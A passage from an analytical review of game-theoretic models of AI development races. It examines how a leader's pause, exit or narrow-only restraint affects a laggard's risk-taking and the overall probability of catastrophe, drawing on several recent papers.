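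The model includes both of these safer cases. If low-tech performance is only 0.112, a laggard that deploys wins just 0.2% of the time, so it waits even at an enmity of 0.99. A laggard that catches up is more careful for two reasons. It can deploy the same capability with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, and it has an even chance of winning the race to mastery, so it has less reason to gamble.

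A hopeless laggard gives up only because the model assumes that enmity is below 1. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They quote a warning that officials in an AI race might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The draft excludes an enmity of 1.2, but at that level the laggard with a low-tech performance of 0.112 gambles too.

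*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people gamble when they trail. In its laboratory race, lagging participants chose the unsafe option more often.

### A leader that deploys only the safer version

Stafford and his co-authors do not analyse narrow-only restraint, so this paragraph applies their model to it. The closest match to a narrow system is the less capable version available to a leader at level 2. A leader that deploys only that version gives up some power for a system it understands better. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports a similar view among experts, who think narrow AI is safer because it has narrower objectives in a more defined context.

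The effect on the laggard depends first on whether narrow systems are enough to win the strategic advantage. Suppose they are, for example because specialised tools for cyberwarfare or weapons design prove decisive. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader in the table already deploys only the less capable version. If it promised to build nothing else, it would still threaten to win, the laggard would still gamble, and disaster risk would still be 41%.

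If narrow systems cannot win the advantage, a leader that builds only narrow systems is in effect waiting, and the laggard's response depends on what the leader might do later. If the leader instead exits the race, the laggard can wait until it masters the technology, and disaster risk is zero.

But the leader might keep studying general AI and deploy it once mastered. Suppose the leader deploys nothing decisive until then, unless the laggard catches up, in which case both deploy the less capable version. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard's expected loss from holding back falls to about 0.69, from 0.84 when the leader was deploying. Gambling is no longer worthwhile for the laggard, and disaster risk falls from 41% to 3%. The leader's expected loss also falls, from 0.51 to 0.24.

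However, the leader would find this restraint hard to maintain. Once the laggard is waiting, the leader can reduce its own expected loss slightly further, to about 0.22, by deploying the less capable version. A laggard that expects this will gamble, so the relief view holds in this case only if the laggard believes the leader will keep waiting.

The same restraint can also backfire. At an enmity of 0.99 and a low-tech performance of 0.149, both near the limits of what the model allows with these values, the laggard gambles even if the leader waits, and waiting raises the disaster risk from 38% to 67%. When both states deploy, the leader often wins safely before the laggard can cause a disaster, and a waiting leader gives up that chance. This case does not quite fit the temptation view either, since the laggard would have gambled anyway and the leader's restraint only gives it more turns to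 do so.

The leader can also affect the laggard's choice by sharing safety research. In one of the draft's examples, where enmity is 0.3, the laggard is willing to wait if deploying the most capable version it can build carries a 17% to 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy their most capable versions at every stage. A leader that stopped and published research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous. A much larger improvement would reduce the danger. Sharing is more likely to help when rivals are very hostile, because they may already be deploying their riskiest systems.

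### Pause or race

Roussel and colleagues reach the temptation view in a different way. The Subversion outcome comes from their May 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. In that outcome, the laggard races at a safety level of *s* = 0.85 against a leader that takes every precaution. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If control of the technology is lost, every state loses *C*.

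The better-placed state can lose. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the lead gap and σ is technological uncertainty (unrelated to σ1 and σ2 above). A state that races against a paused rival gains 0.15 in effective capability, the same amount it gives up in safety.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so that losing is worth nothing. With a lead gap of 0.1, the laggard wins 27% of the time if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, it is effectively 0.05 ahead and wins 62% of the time. With a gap of 0.3, racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%.

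Whether the laggard uses this opportunity depends on *C*. At a gap of 0.3, the laggard's chance of winning if it pauses is 0.047, so pausing is worth 0.047. Racing raises that chance to 0.182, but a win then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.182 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing is therefore better for the laggard when *C* is below 3.93. At a gap of 0.1, the threshold is 2.79.

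The leader's choice depends on what it expects the laggard to do. Suppose the gap is 0.1. If the laggard pauses, the leader wins 73% of the time by pausing and 92% by racing, and it prefers to pause once *C* is above 0.39. If the laggard races, a leader that pauses wins only 38% of the time and also suffers any catastrophe the laggard causes. It then pauses only if *C* is above 4.31. The table gives the lowest value of *C* at which each state pauses.

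| Lead gap | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.3 | Any | Any | 3.93 | 17.79 |

These thresholds produce the four regions, which Roussel and his co-authors call worlds. At a gap of 0.1, both states race if *C* is below 2.79 ("Preemption"). Between 2.79 and 4.31 ("Trust"), each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Above 4.31 ("Safe Harmony"), the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too.

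At a gap of 0.3, the leader always pauses, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard also pauses if *C* is above 3.93. If *C* is lower, the laggard races, and the outcome is Subversion. With these values, Subversion can occur only if the gap is larger than about 0.13. In a closer race, any catastrophe severe enough to make the leader pause against a racing laggard is also severe enough to make the laggard pause.

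The further behind a laggard is, the larger *C* must be to deter it from racing. A distant laggard has almost no chance of winning carefully, so it sacrifices little by racing, and it causes a catastrophe only if it wins. Unlike the hopeless laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gives up, this one races against a paused leader however far behind it is, as long as *C* is below about 4.2.

Pausing is still a sound choice for the leader when the laggard gambles, because it makes the race much safer than if both states raced. If both race, the disaster risk is 15% whoever wins. In Subversion at a gap of 0.3, the laggard wins 18% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, so the risk is 2.7%. The laggard is still less careful than it would be if it paused. The leader would prefer that the laggard pause too, which would remove the remaining risk and raise the leader's own chance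 of winning from 82% to 95%.

A pause in this model is a full-safety commitment, so Subversion does not describe narrow-only restraint directly. After an exit, the laggard pauses at any value of *C*. After a freeze, its choice again depends on the chance that the leader will return. When *C* is 1 and a returning leader would take every precaution, the laggard races only if it thinks the chance of a return is above 64% at a gap of 0.1, or 79% at a gap of 0.3. The threshold is higher at the wider gap because racing does less to help a distant laggard win if the leader returns.

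*C* is a matter of perception, and Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments and the public increasingly believe losing control would be very bad. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries in 2023, and new government AI safety institutes. None of this measures *C*, and the polls surveyed Americans. To stop, a laggard that is 0.3 behind must believe that losing control would be almost four times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard's own belief matters here, and the laggard may not be alarmed enough to stop even if the leader is.

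### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

In Roussel and colleagues' model, everyone pauses if *C* is large enough, but Tan argues that in a race to deploy AGI the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference. Suppose a safe deployment is worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the other side. The system is safe with probability π, deploying costs *I*, and each side loses *D* in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The state that lets its rival deploy expects −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π.

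For example, if *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 20, a state deploys as soon as *V* reaches 1.25. If it counted the cost of catastrophe and had no rival, it would wait until *V* was 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower limit at 1.25, so the region widens as *D* increases.

The catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares deploying with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In the Roussel model, a state that pauses makes it more likely that a careful developer wins, so its choice affects the risk and *C* matters. Tan's comparison no longer applies to a laggard whose rival has stopped. If the laggard does not deploy, nobody does, so it has a reason to wait until *V* reaches 6.25. Tan reaches the same conclusion about a leader that can verify that its rival is far from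 deployment.

Tan also warns of a "breakout", in which a lagging state sees its rival nearing deployment and rushes out an unsafe system in self-defence. A leader that freezes just short of AGI could provoke this, since it may appear to be about to finish. Whether the laggard relaxes or rushes would then depend on whether it can verify that the leader has stopped.

### When the danger peaks

The two main models use different scales. If a win is worth 1, a loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, then the enmity used in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is *W*/(1 + *C*). With *W* = 1, *C* = 1 is the same as an enmity of 0.5, and *C* = 3.93 is the same as an enmity of about 0.2. The Roussel laggard is therefore willing to gamble when losing is only a fifth as bad as catastrophe, while the laggard in the earlier table needs an enmity of about 0.8. This is mostly because the Roussel laggard's gamble is much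 safer. Its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, whereas nearly four in five of the race-ending deployments in the other model end in disaster.

The two models also differ on when disaster is most likely. With *C* = 1, both states in the Roussel model race at every gap up to about 0.22, and the risk of disaster is 15%. Beyond that the leader pauses, and the risk drops to 5% and keeps falling as the gap grows. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, at an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 7% in a tie, 41% when the laggard is behind but capable, and about 8% when the laggard is hopeless.

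The models disagree because they make different assumptions about safety when a laggard catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard has learned something by then, so it can deploy the same capability at less risk. In the Roussel model, a state that races always has a 15% risk, however much it knows, so a smaller gap only makes the laggard more likely to win by racing.

This matters for a leader that freezes, because a freeze closes the gap. If enmity is high and knowledge makes systems safer, it is good for the laggard to catch up, and the main danger is that it gambles before then. If knowledge does not make systems safer, a freeze becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Shrinking the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises a racing laggard's chance of beating a paused leader from 18% to 62%. With *C* = 1, the leader would then want to race again. AI developers probably learn some safety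 by building capable systems, but neither paper measures how much.

Stafford and his co-authors suggest that in a race that ends when one side gives up, corner-cutting might instead peak around the point where the race stops being competitive, because a little extra effort matters most there. A leader's stop could push a race towards that point from either side, by bringing a rival with no hope of winning back into contention or by persuading a capable one that it no longer needs to hurry.

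### More than two rivals, and other levels of risk

Both models have two players and, as in the basic contest, a leader's exit removes the danger only if a single laggard remains. Suppose two laggards remain, both at level 1, with the values from the earlier table and an enmity of 0.9. At first both wait, since neither is behind. But one will almost certainly reach level 2 first, and the other then gambles. The risk of disaster is 41%, the same as in the race between the leader and a single laggard. The exit does gain time, because the two laggards wait about 50 periods on average before either moves up a level, while a race in which both states are deploying usually ends within about four.

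Stafford and his co-authors report that Proposition 2 also holds with three or more racers. At intermediate levels of enmity and low-tech performance, they find a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. If one of the two leaders stopped, the race would lose this balance, but their draft does not analyze that case. They also suspect that more racers would make a close race riskier, because each has less chance of mastering the technology first. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that a third state would shrink the regions in which pausing is rational.

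The results also depend on the fixed levels of risk. If racing in the Roussel model meant a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.85, a laggard 0.3 behind would have an even chance of beating a paused leader, and disaster risk in Subversion would be 15% instead of 2.7%. But the laggard would also be easier to deter, since it would pause once *C* was above 2.0 instead of 3.9.

A model with only two safety levels also misses small cuts in safety. At *C* = 5 and a gap of 0.3, the laggard prefers a full pause to a 15% risk. If it could choose any safety level, it would do best to accept a risk of about 6% instead of pausing fully, raising its chance of winning from 5% to 8%. The overall risk of disaster would then be only about 0.5%. Roussel and his co-authors suggest adding a middle option, in which a state continues developing with more attention to safety, but expect it to be rational only in a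 narrow set of circumstances.

The most important fixed value in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is the zero risk at level 3, the highest level of knowledge. The paper also tests a version in which level 3 still carries some risk, and the comparison between a gap and a tie is largely unchanged. But the change makes a significant difference when the leader exits. In the original model, a lone laggard waits until it reaches level 3 and then deploys without danger. If level 3 still carries some risk, the laggard must accept that risk or never use the technology, even though it has no rival.

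## Models in which a follower races until it draws level

In the models so far, developers want to win a race, so a laggard with no rivals left has little reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh instead study firms that earn money from their AI while developing it and profit from going faster even when nobody is close behind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the laggard, which they call the follower, races whenever it trails, so the danger depends on what the two firms do once they are level. The figures in this section are calculated from the models' formulas unless credited to an author.

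At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. A firm on the threshold can pace, meaning it advances at speed *g* and so stays there.

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its rival's progress lowers its profit, but α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms ignore any other harm it does, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

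The hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A laggard therefore adds no danger while it is behind, however fast it goes, and adds danger only if it passes the leader and is above the threshold. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a state that knows less is more likely to cause a disaster with the same system.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

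In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it draws level. This raises its profit without adding danger, and a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. If the leader is at or not far above the threshold, it paces or pauses until the laggard catches up, sometimes after racing a little further. If the threshold is very far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. Once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up, both firms advance at speed *g* and the hazard stays at zero.

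Whether firms can sustain this depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. The actual hazard can rise as the firms go further. A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing firm by 1 − *g*. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm switches from pacing to racing while its rival's speed stays the same, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α. These two increases in growth rate are the cutoffs between three regimes.

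| Effective hazard | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2 | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Firms race, and pacing together cannot last |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Firms may race or pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Firms may pace, but racing at all times is not an equilibrium |

Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races forever earns more than it would from joint pacing, whatever its rival does. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival always races, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

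Fudenberg and Koh's main example uses the values in the table and has an effective hazard of 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. Per unit of current profit, pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together about 0.34. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the laggard is at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed, which keeps it on the threshold, while the laggard races. After 0.2 units of time, both have reached 0.30 without any danger. If the laggard now paces, both firms stay safe for good, and the slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader does best to race too, but it has lost its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the slowdown is then worth 0.3396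 to the leader, against 0.3448 for racing from the start, so a leader that expects the laggard to keep racing will not slow down.

The laggard sprints until the firms are level whether or not it intends to pace after that, so its sprint while the leader holds back is weak evidence for the temptation view.

### A leader that never comes back

A leader that permanently gives up general AI never meets the laggard at the frontier. In the example, the laggard passes the stationary leader after 0.1 units of time and reaches the threshold 0.1 units later. The laggard has caused no danger by then, but it must now decide alone whether to pace or keep racing.

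A lone laggard's incentives differ from those of a firm with an active rival. When two firms pace together and one starts racing, the other can race too, which reduces the first one's gain. A leader that has left for good cannot respond, so the lone laggard gains the full (1 − *g*)α from racing and paces only if the hazard is above the higher cutoff. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. Two active firms could pace together because 0.9 is above their cutoff of 0.5, but a lone laggard would race forever because 0.9 is below its cutoff of 1.0, and disaster would be certain to happen eventually.

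In the basic contest with two teams, one team's exit instead removes the risk, because the remaining team is sure to win and gains nothing from more speed.

The result also depends on how quickly the hazard grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, and a lone laggard paces because pacing is worth 0.50 times its current profit and racing about 0.47. If the hazard were 4 times the distance, two active firms could still pace together, but a lone laggard would race.

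A leader that froze but could restart would have more influence. If it resumed at full speed as soon as the laggard went above the threshold, the laggard in the example would pace at any positive hazard, because racing would bring back a competitor that cuts into its profit. The threat is believable, since a firm that is behind wants to race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh show how firms can sustain pacing with a similar threat, in which each firm races forever once the other stops pacing. A company that has disbanded its general-AI team and sold its chips cannot make such a threat.

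A departing leader could still help by speeding up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the lone laggard's cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, so the laggard would pace.

Leaving the race is expensive for a firm that cares only about profit. If the laggard paces after passing it, the stopped leader's position is worth about 0.27 per unit of initial profit, less than it would get from racing or slowing down temporarily. This figure excludes anything it might earn from new narrow systems.

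### Hidden capability

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models become visible, and start to earn profit and create danger, only after a fixed deployment lag. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has built a hidden lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag.

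Whatever the lag, pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard itself never reaches the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the earlier values, that maximum is about 0.6 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would build a lead of 0.3, enough to earn about 84% more profit than pacing would have.

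The lag also means that after a leader stops, its rivals still see the systems it built earlier, so for a while they cannot tell a real stop from a secret race. The leader's threat to restart is weaker if it is slow to notice that the laggard has left the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in firms, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

### When stopping is permanent

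*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) comes closest to modeling exit, because a firm that stops can't restart. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and each new level of the frontier adds danger, as if reaching some unknown level would trigger a disaster.

When one firm stops, the other has less incentive to continue, because the model assumes that a firm's own progress is worth at least as much when its rival is more capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms divide a market according to their capabilities, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 with each unit of capability. If neither stops early, they stop together at a capability level of about 3.5. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with a moderate degree of rivalry, shows what happens if one firm stops sooner.

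| Level at which one firm stops | Level at which its rival stops | Disaster risk over the whole race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 78% |

The earlier a firm stops, the sooner its rival does too. But the rival never stops before level 1.9, where a monopolist would stop. A leader that stops can therefore remove the danger that comes from rivalry, but not the danger a firm would accept without competition. The firm that stops also loses market share. If it stops at level 2, its rival ends up with about 69% of the market.

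A follower that is behind when the leader stops can catch up without adding risk, because the leader has already reached those levels. It then continues to the same level as a rival that had been tied with the leader. In the model, restricting itself to narrow systems is therefore most useful if the leader does so while its general systems are still weak.

Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could reverse if the second firm's technology also adds to the danger. One firm's exit would then lower the risk for the remaining firm, which might therefore race for longer. This resembles the temptation view, except that the rival races for longer because racing has become safer.

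### Seeing and trusting a stop

A firm that faces high danger wants to stop only if its rival does, so it matters how soon the rival finds out about a stop. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is a constant 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops while its rival races on.

In this example, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing forever can be an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. That is a very long delay, since a disaster would come after one unit on average. With faster news, the race ends in every equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may race somewhat too far.

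Doubts about the rival are a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two units of time on average, the example has three zones:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, but neither firm will stop first.
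- Above about 17%, racing forever becomes unlikely between two rational firms. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the probability is at most about 4%.

When trust is low, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make a joint stop harder. Two firms that plan to stop on the same date may each be tempted to continue until they see the other stop, because fast news means they lose little by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh give a case where faster news initially prevents a joint stop, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is much faster.

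A leader that stops unilaterally avoids this problem because it has already gone first, and faster news can only help it. Its stop ends the race if the rival is rational, the danger is high enough and the news arrives in time. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger would behave like the type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume racing, threats to do so could prolong the race or support an earlier stop. A narrow-only policy that a company could drop next year is therefore less reassuring than the permanent stop in the model.

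### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Neither model explains how a laggard catches up, beyond letting it move at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the laggard two sources of progress, its own research and the spread of knowledge from the leader (diffusion). Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed covers this range in 18 months, and the laggard is six months behind.

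Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first provides 81% of the laggard's progress. If the leader halts, the laggard has less left to copy as the gap shrinks, and its speed falls by more than half by the time it draws level. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the leader's six-month lead.

If the laggard's own research speed is constant, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of the laggard's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. A laggard that relies mostly on copying therefore takes much longer to catch up than its lag suggests, while one that relies on its own research takes about as long as its lag.

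The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lag, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan inferred the 81% from these two figures. A laggard still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the rate of diffusion would extend the original 12 months to 14.9.

Gan calculates that a leader could keep its lead indefinitely without racing if it devoted about 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, because the laggard's own research is slow. In one of the paper's cases, a leader that devotes only 0.5% loses its lead after about 20 months. A leader that builds only narrow systems does no general research, so it loses its lead within a year.

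A leader that freezes and relies on being able to restart also runs the risk that the laggard pauses too, as the relief view would suggest, but later resumes in secret. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, the laggard can then catch up faster. Gan finds that the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of joint pausing and to 5.7 after two years, although the capability gap hasn't changed. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for a voluntary agreement after month 18.9.

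### The laggard's own safety practices

Gan, unlike Fudenberg and Koh, treats the laggard's programme as a separate source of danger even while it trails. Each developer's hazard depends on how capable its systems are, how fast that capability is rising and how much safety knowledge it has built up. The laggard gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate.

A leader's caution can backfire when a follower races until it draws level. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the probability of catastrophe in the leader's own programme from 75% to 65%. When the model includes a racing laggard, the same ceiling raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and the laggard, which has less safety knowledge, catches up.

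A total halt at the start works differently, and its value depends on what happens after one developer finishes. Gan compares a case in which the first developer to finish can end the danger from the other, for example by a defensive intervention, with a case in which both programmes run to completion. For the second case, Gan also tests what happens if the laggard matches the leader's normal rate of safety learning, or if it keeps its own slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress (the safety-spillover scenario).

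The first two rows of the table give Gan's results. The last row applies the same equations to a leader that stops permanently at the start but continues its normal safety research. This row includes only the danger from the laggard.

| Leader's conduct | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion | Both run, laggard learns safety at the leader's rate | Both run, laggard adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
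|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months for safety work, then races | 29% | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Stops for good | 62% | 62% | 14% | 14% |

Stopping for good is better than racing in every column. It is worse than a temporary pause only if the leader, after resuming, would finish first and then neutralise the laggard. If finishing first would not give the leader that power, resuming makes things worse, because it adds a second dangerous programme and diffusion from the advancing leader speeds up the laggard.

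Once the laggard has passed a leader that has stopped for good, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research. It reaches the top of the scale about 48 months after the leader stops, whereas the leader would have taken 18. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so this delay accounts for much of the benefit. The delay also explains why doubling the laggard's rate of safety learning cuts the risk from 62% to 14%.

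These percentages describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. They assume that the laggard races at full speed and learns about safety at a fixed rate, whatever the leader does. The 62% is therefore the risk if the leader's exit makes the laggard neither more careful nor more reckless. The calculation also assumes that the laggard's computing power keeps growing at the same rate and that it gets none of the leader's chips or researchers.

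## Models of what the leader leaves to its rivals

A leader that turns to narrow systems would probably keep most of its computing power, but some of the people who joined it to build general AI would leave for labs still trying to build it. Its rivals would have one fewer competitor and one fewer source of lessons about what goes wrong in deployment. They might or might not copy its restraint.

### Fewer firms, and where the resources go

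Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but its system is more likely to cause a disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster.

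In the model, each firm expects to gain from AGI being built if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms expect to lose and race anyway. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

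A small example has all of these properties. Its formulas are an illustration, not the paper's own. Each of *n* identical firms has resources *R* and puts a fraction *f* into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of *fR* per year, and its system causes a disaster with probability *f*. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster costs every firm *D*. Payoffs are discounted at a rate *r*. A firm's best choice satisfies

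1 − 2(1 + *D*)*f* = *U*,

where *U* is the value the firm expects from the race as it stands. A firm that expects a lot from the race has more to lose by hurrying, so it chooses a lower *f*. In equilibrium, *U* is

*fR*[1 − *f*(1 + *nD*)] / (*r* + *nfR*).

*U* is zero when the number of firms, *n*, equals the critical number, 2 + 1/*D*. More resources move *U* further from zero, so firms become more careful when *n* is below the critical number and less careful when it is above.

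Suppose *D* = 1, which makes the critical number three. Let *R* be 0.5 and *r* 0.05, so a firm that put everything into speed would take two years on average to reach AGI. The table shows the disaster risk when one firm exits and its resources either leave the industry or pass to the remaining firms in equal shares. The expected time until AGI is in brackets.

| Firms at first | All racing | After exit, resources gone | After exit, resources passed on |
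|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4% (4.7 years) | 14.5% (13.8 years) | 11.6% (8.6 years) |
| 3 | 25.0% (2.7 years) | 21.4% (4.7 years) | 21.0% (3.2 years) |
| 5 | 28.2% (1.4 years) | 27.0% (1.9 years) | 27.1% (1.5 years) |

Exit lowers the risk in every row, mostly because one fewer firm is racing. Whether rivals inherit the leader's resources affects timing more than risk. If only one or two firms remain, inheriting the resources makes them slightly safer, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. If four remain, it makes them slightly more dangerous. In all three races, AGI arrives sooner if the rivals inherit the resources, which leaves governments less time to act.

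The results that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report imply the same signs, with one exception. Passing the leader's resources on to its rivals leaves a fixed pool among fewer competitors, which lowers risk. Also removing the resources lowers risk further above the critical number but raises it below that number, so the net effect below it depends on the model's details. In the example, risk falls overall.

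In the basic contest, exit often raises the risk because the new winner has a narrower lead than the old one. Exit cannot raise the risk this way in the example, because the firms are identical and the new winner is as capable as the old one.

Exit is also bad for the firm that leaves. With three firms racing, each expects a payoff of exactly 0. If one leaves and its resources disappear, the other two expect 0.15 each, but the one that left expects −0.17, because it has given up its chance of winning and can still suffer a disaster.

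A leader that stays in the race but spends more on safety does better than one that leaves. UChicago News reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can benefit everyone. In the three-firm example, the leader could cut its speed fraction from 25% to 20%. The other two would cut theirs to about 24%, the risk would fall to 22.9%, and all three would be slightly better off. If the leader went down to 10%, the risk would fall to 20.3%. The rivals would be less careful than if the leader had left, but the risk would still be lower because the leader might win, and its system would be safer than theirs. However, the leader's expected payoff would then be −0.03, slightly less than from racing.

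Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public AI project can sometimes improve welfare by entering the race. A careful leader that leaves the race removes a similar competitor.

### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn's earlier model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), gives a different result about numbers. Each player chooses how much to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If any player loosens them beyond an unknown critical level, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

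The risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so a player that is more careful than the others reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every player chooses the same safety level, and the player that values winning most determines how high it can be. If the leader is more cautious than its rivals, its exit does not remove the player that creates the danger.

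The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)π/[*N*(*N* + π)], where *N* is the number of players and π is the value of winning to the most reckless player, measured against a loss of 1 from a catastrophe. At π = 0.1, this expression equals 0 with one player, 0.0238 with two and 0.0215 with three. With more players, a small step ahead is less likely to decide the winner. A leader's exit from a race of three would therefore make the remaining two more reckless when π is below 1, but it would reduce the pressure on them when π is above 1. An exit from a race of two would end the competition.

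The two models disagree partly because Polborn's has no finishing date and no budget to divide. Its players cannot use extra resources to improve safety, and they compete on the strength of their technology rather than on how soon they finish. The later model better fits the race to be first to AGI. Polborn's is closer to a market or an arms race in which several systems operate side by side and the least restricted one can endanger everybody.

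Polborn's model also shows why modest restraint by the leader may work better than a complete stop. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, even when a safer one exists, but Polborn notes that only the best equilibrium survives if players move one after another. A leader that moved first could therefore choose the level of safety in that equilibrium and expect its rivals to match it. It would have no reason to expect them to match much tighter restrictions, since they could still gain by loosening their own.

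### Lessons from the leader's deployments

Developers learn about the dangers of AI partly by watching what happens when other developers release it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that decide whether to deploy in the first of two periods or wait until the second. Early deployment shows whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and can learn from its rival's deployment if the two technologies are similar. But the first firm to deploy gains a larger share of the market.

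In the model, firms can deploy too early or too little. In a race to the bottom, both firms deploy too early for fear of losing the market. Too few firms deploy when each prefers to let its rival do the dangerous experiment. For a given first-mover advantage, the race to the bottom occurs when the technology is relatively likely to be safe, and too little deployment occurs when the risk is higher. At still higher risk, neither firm deploys early.

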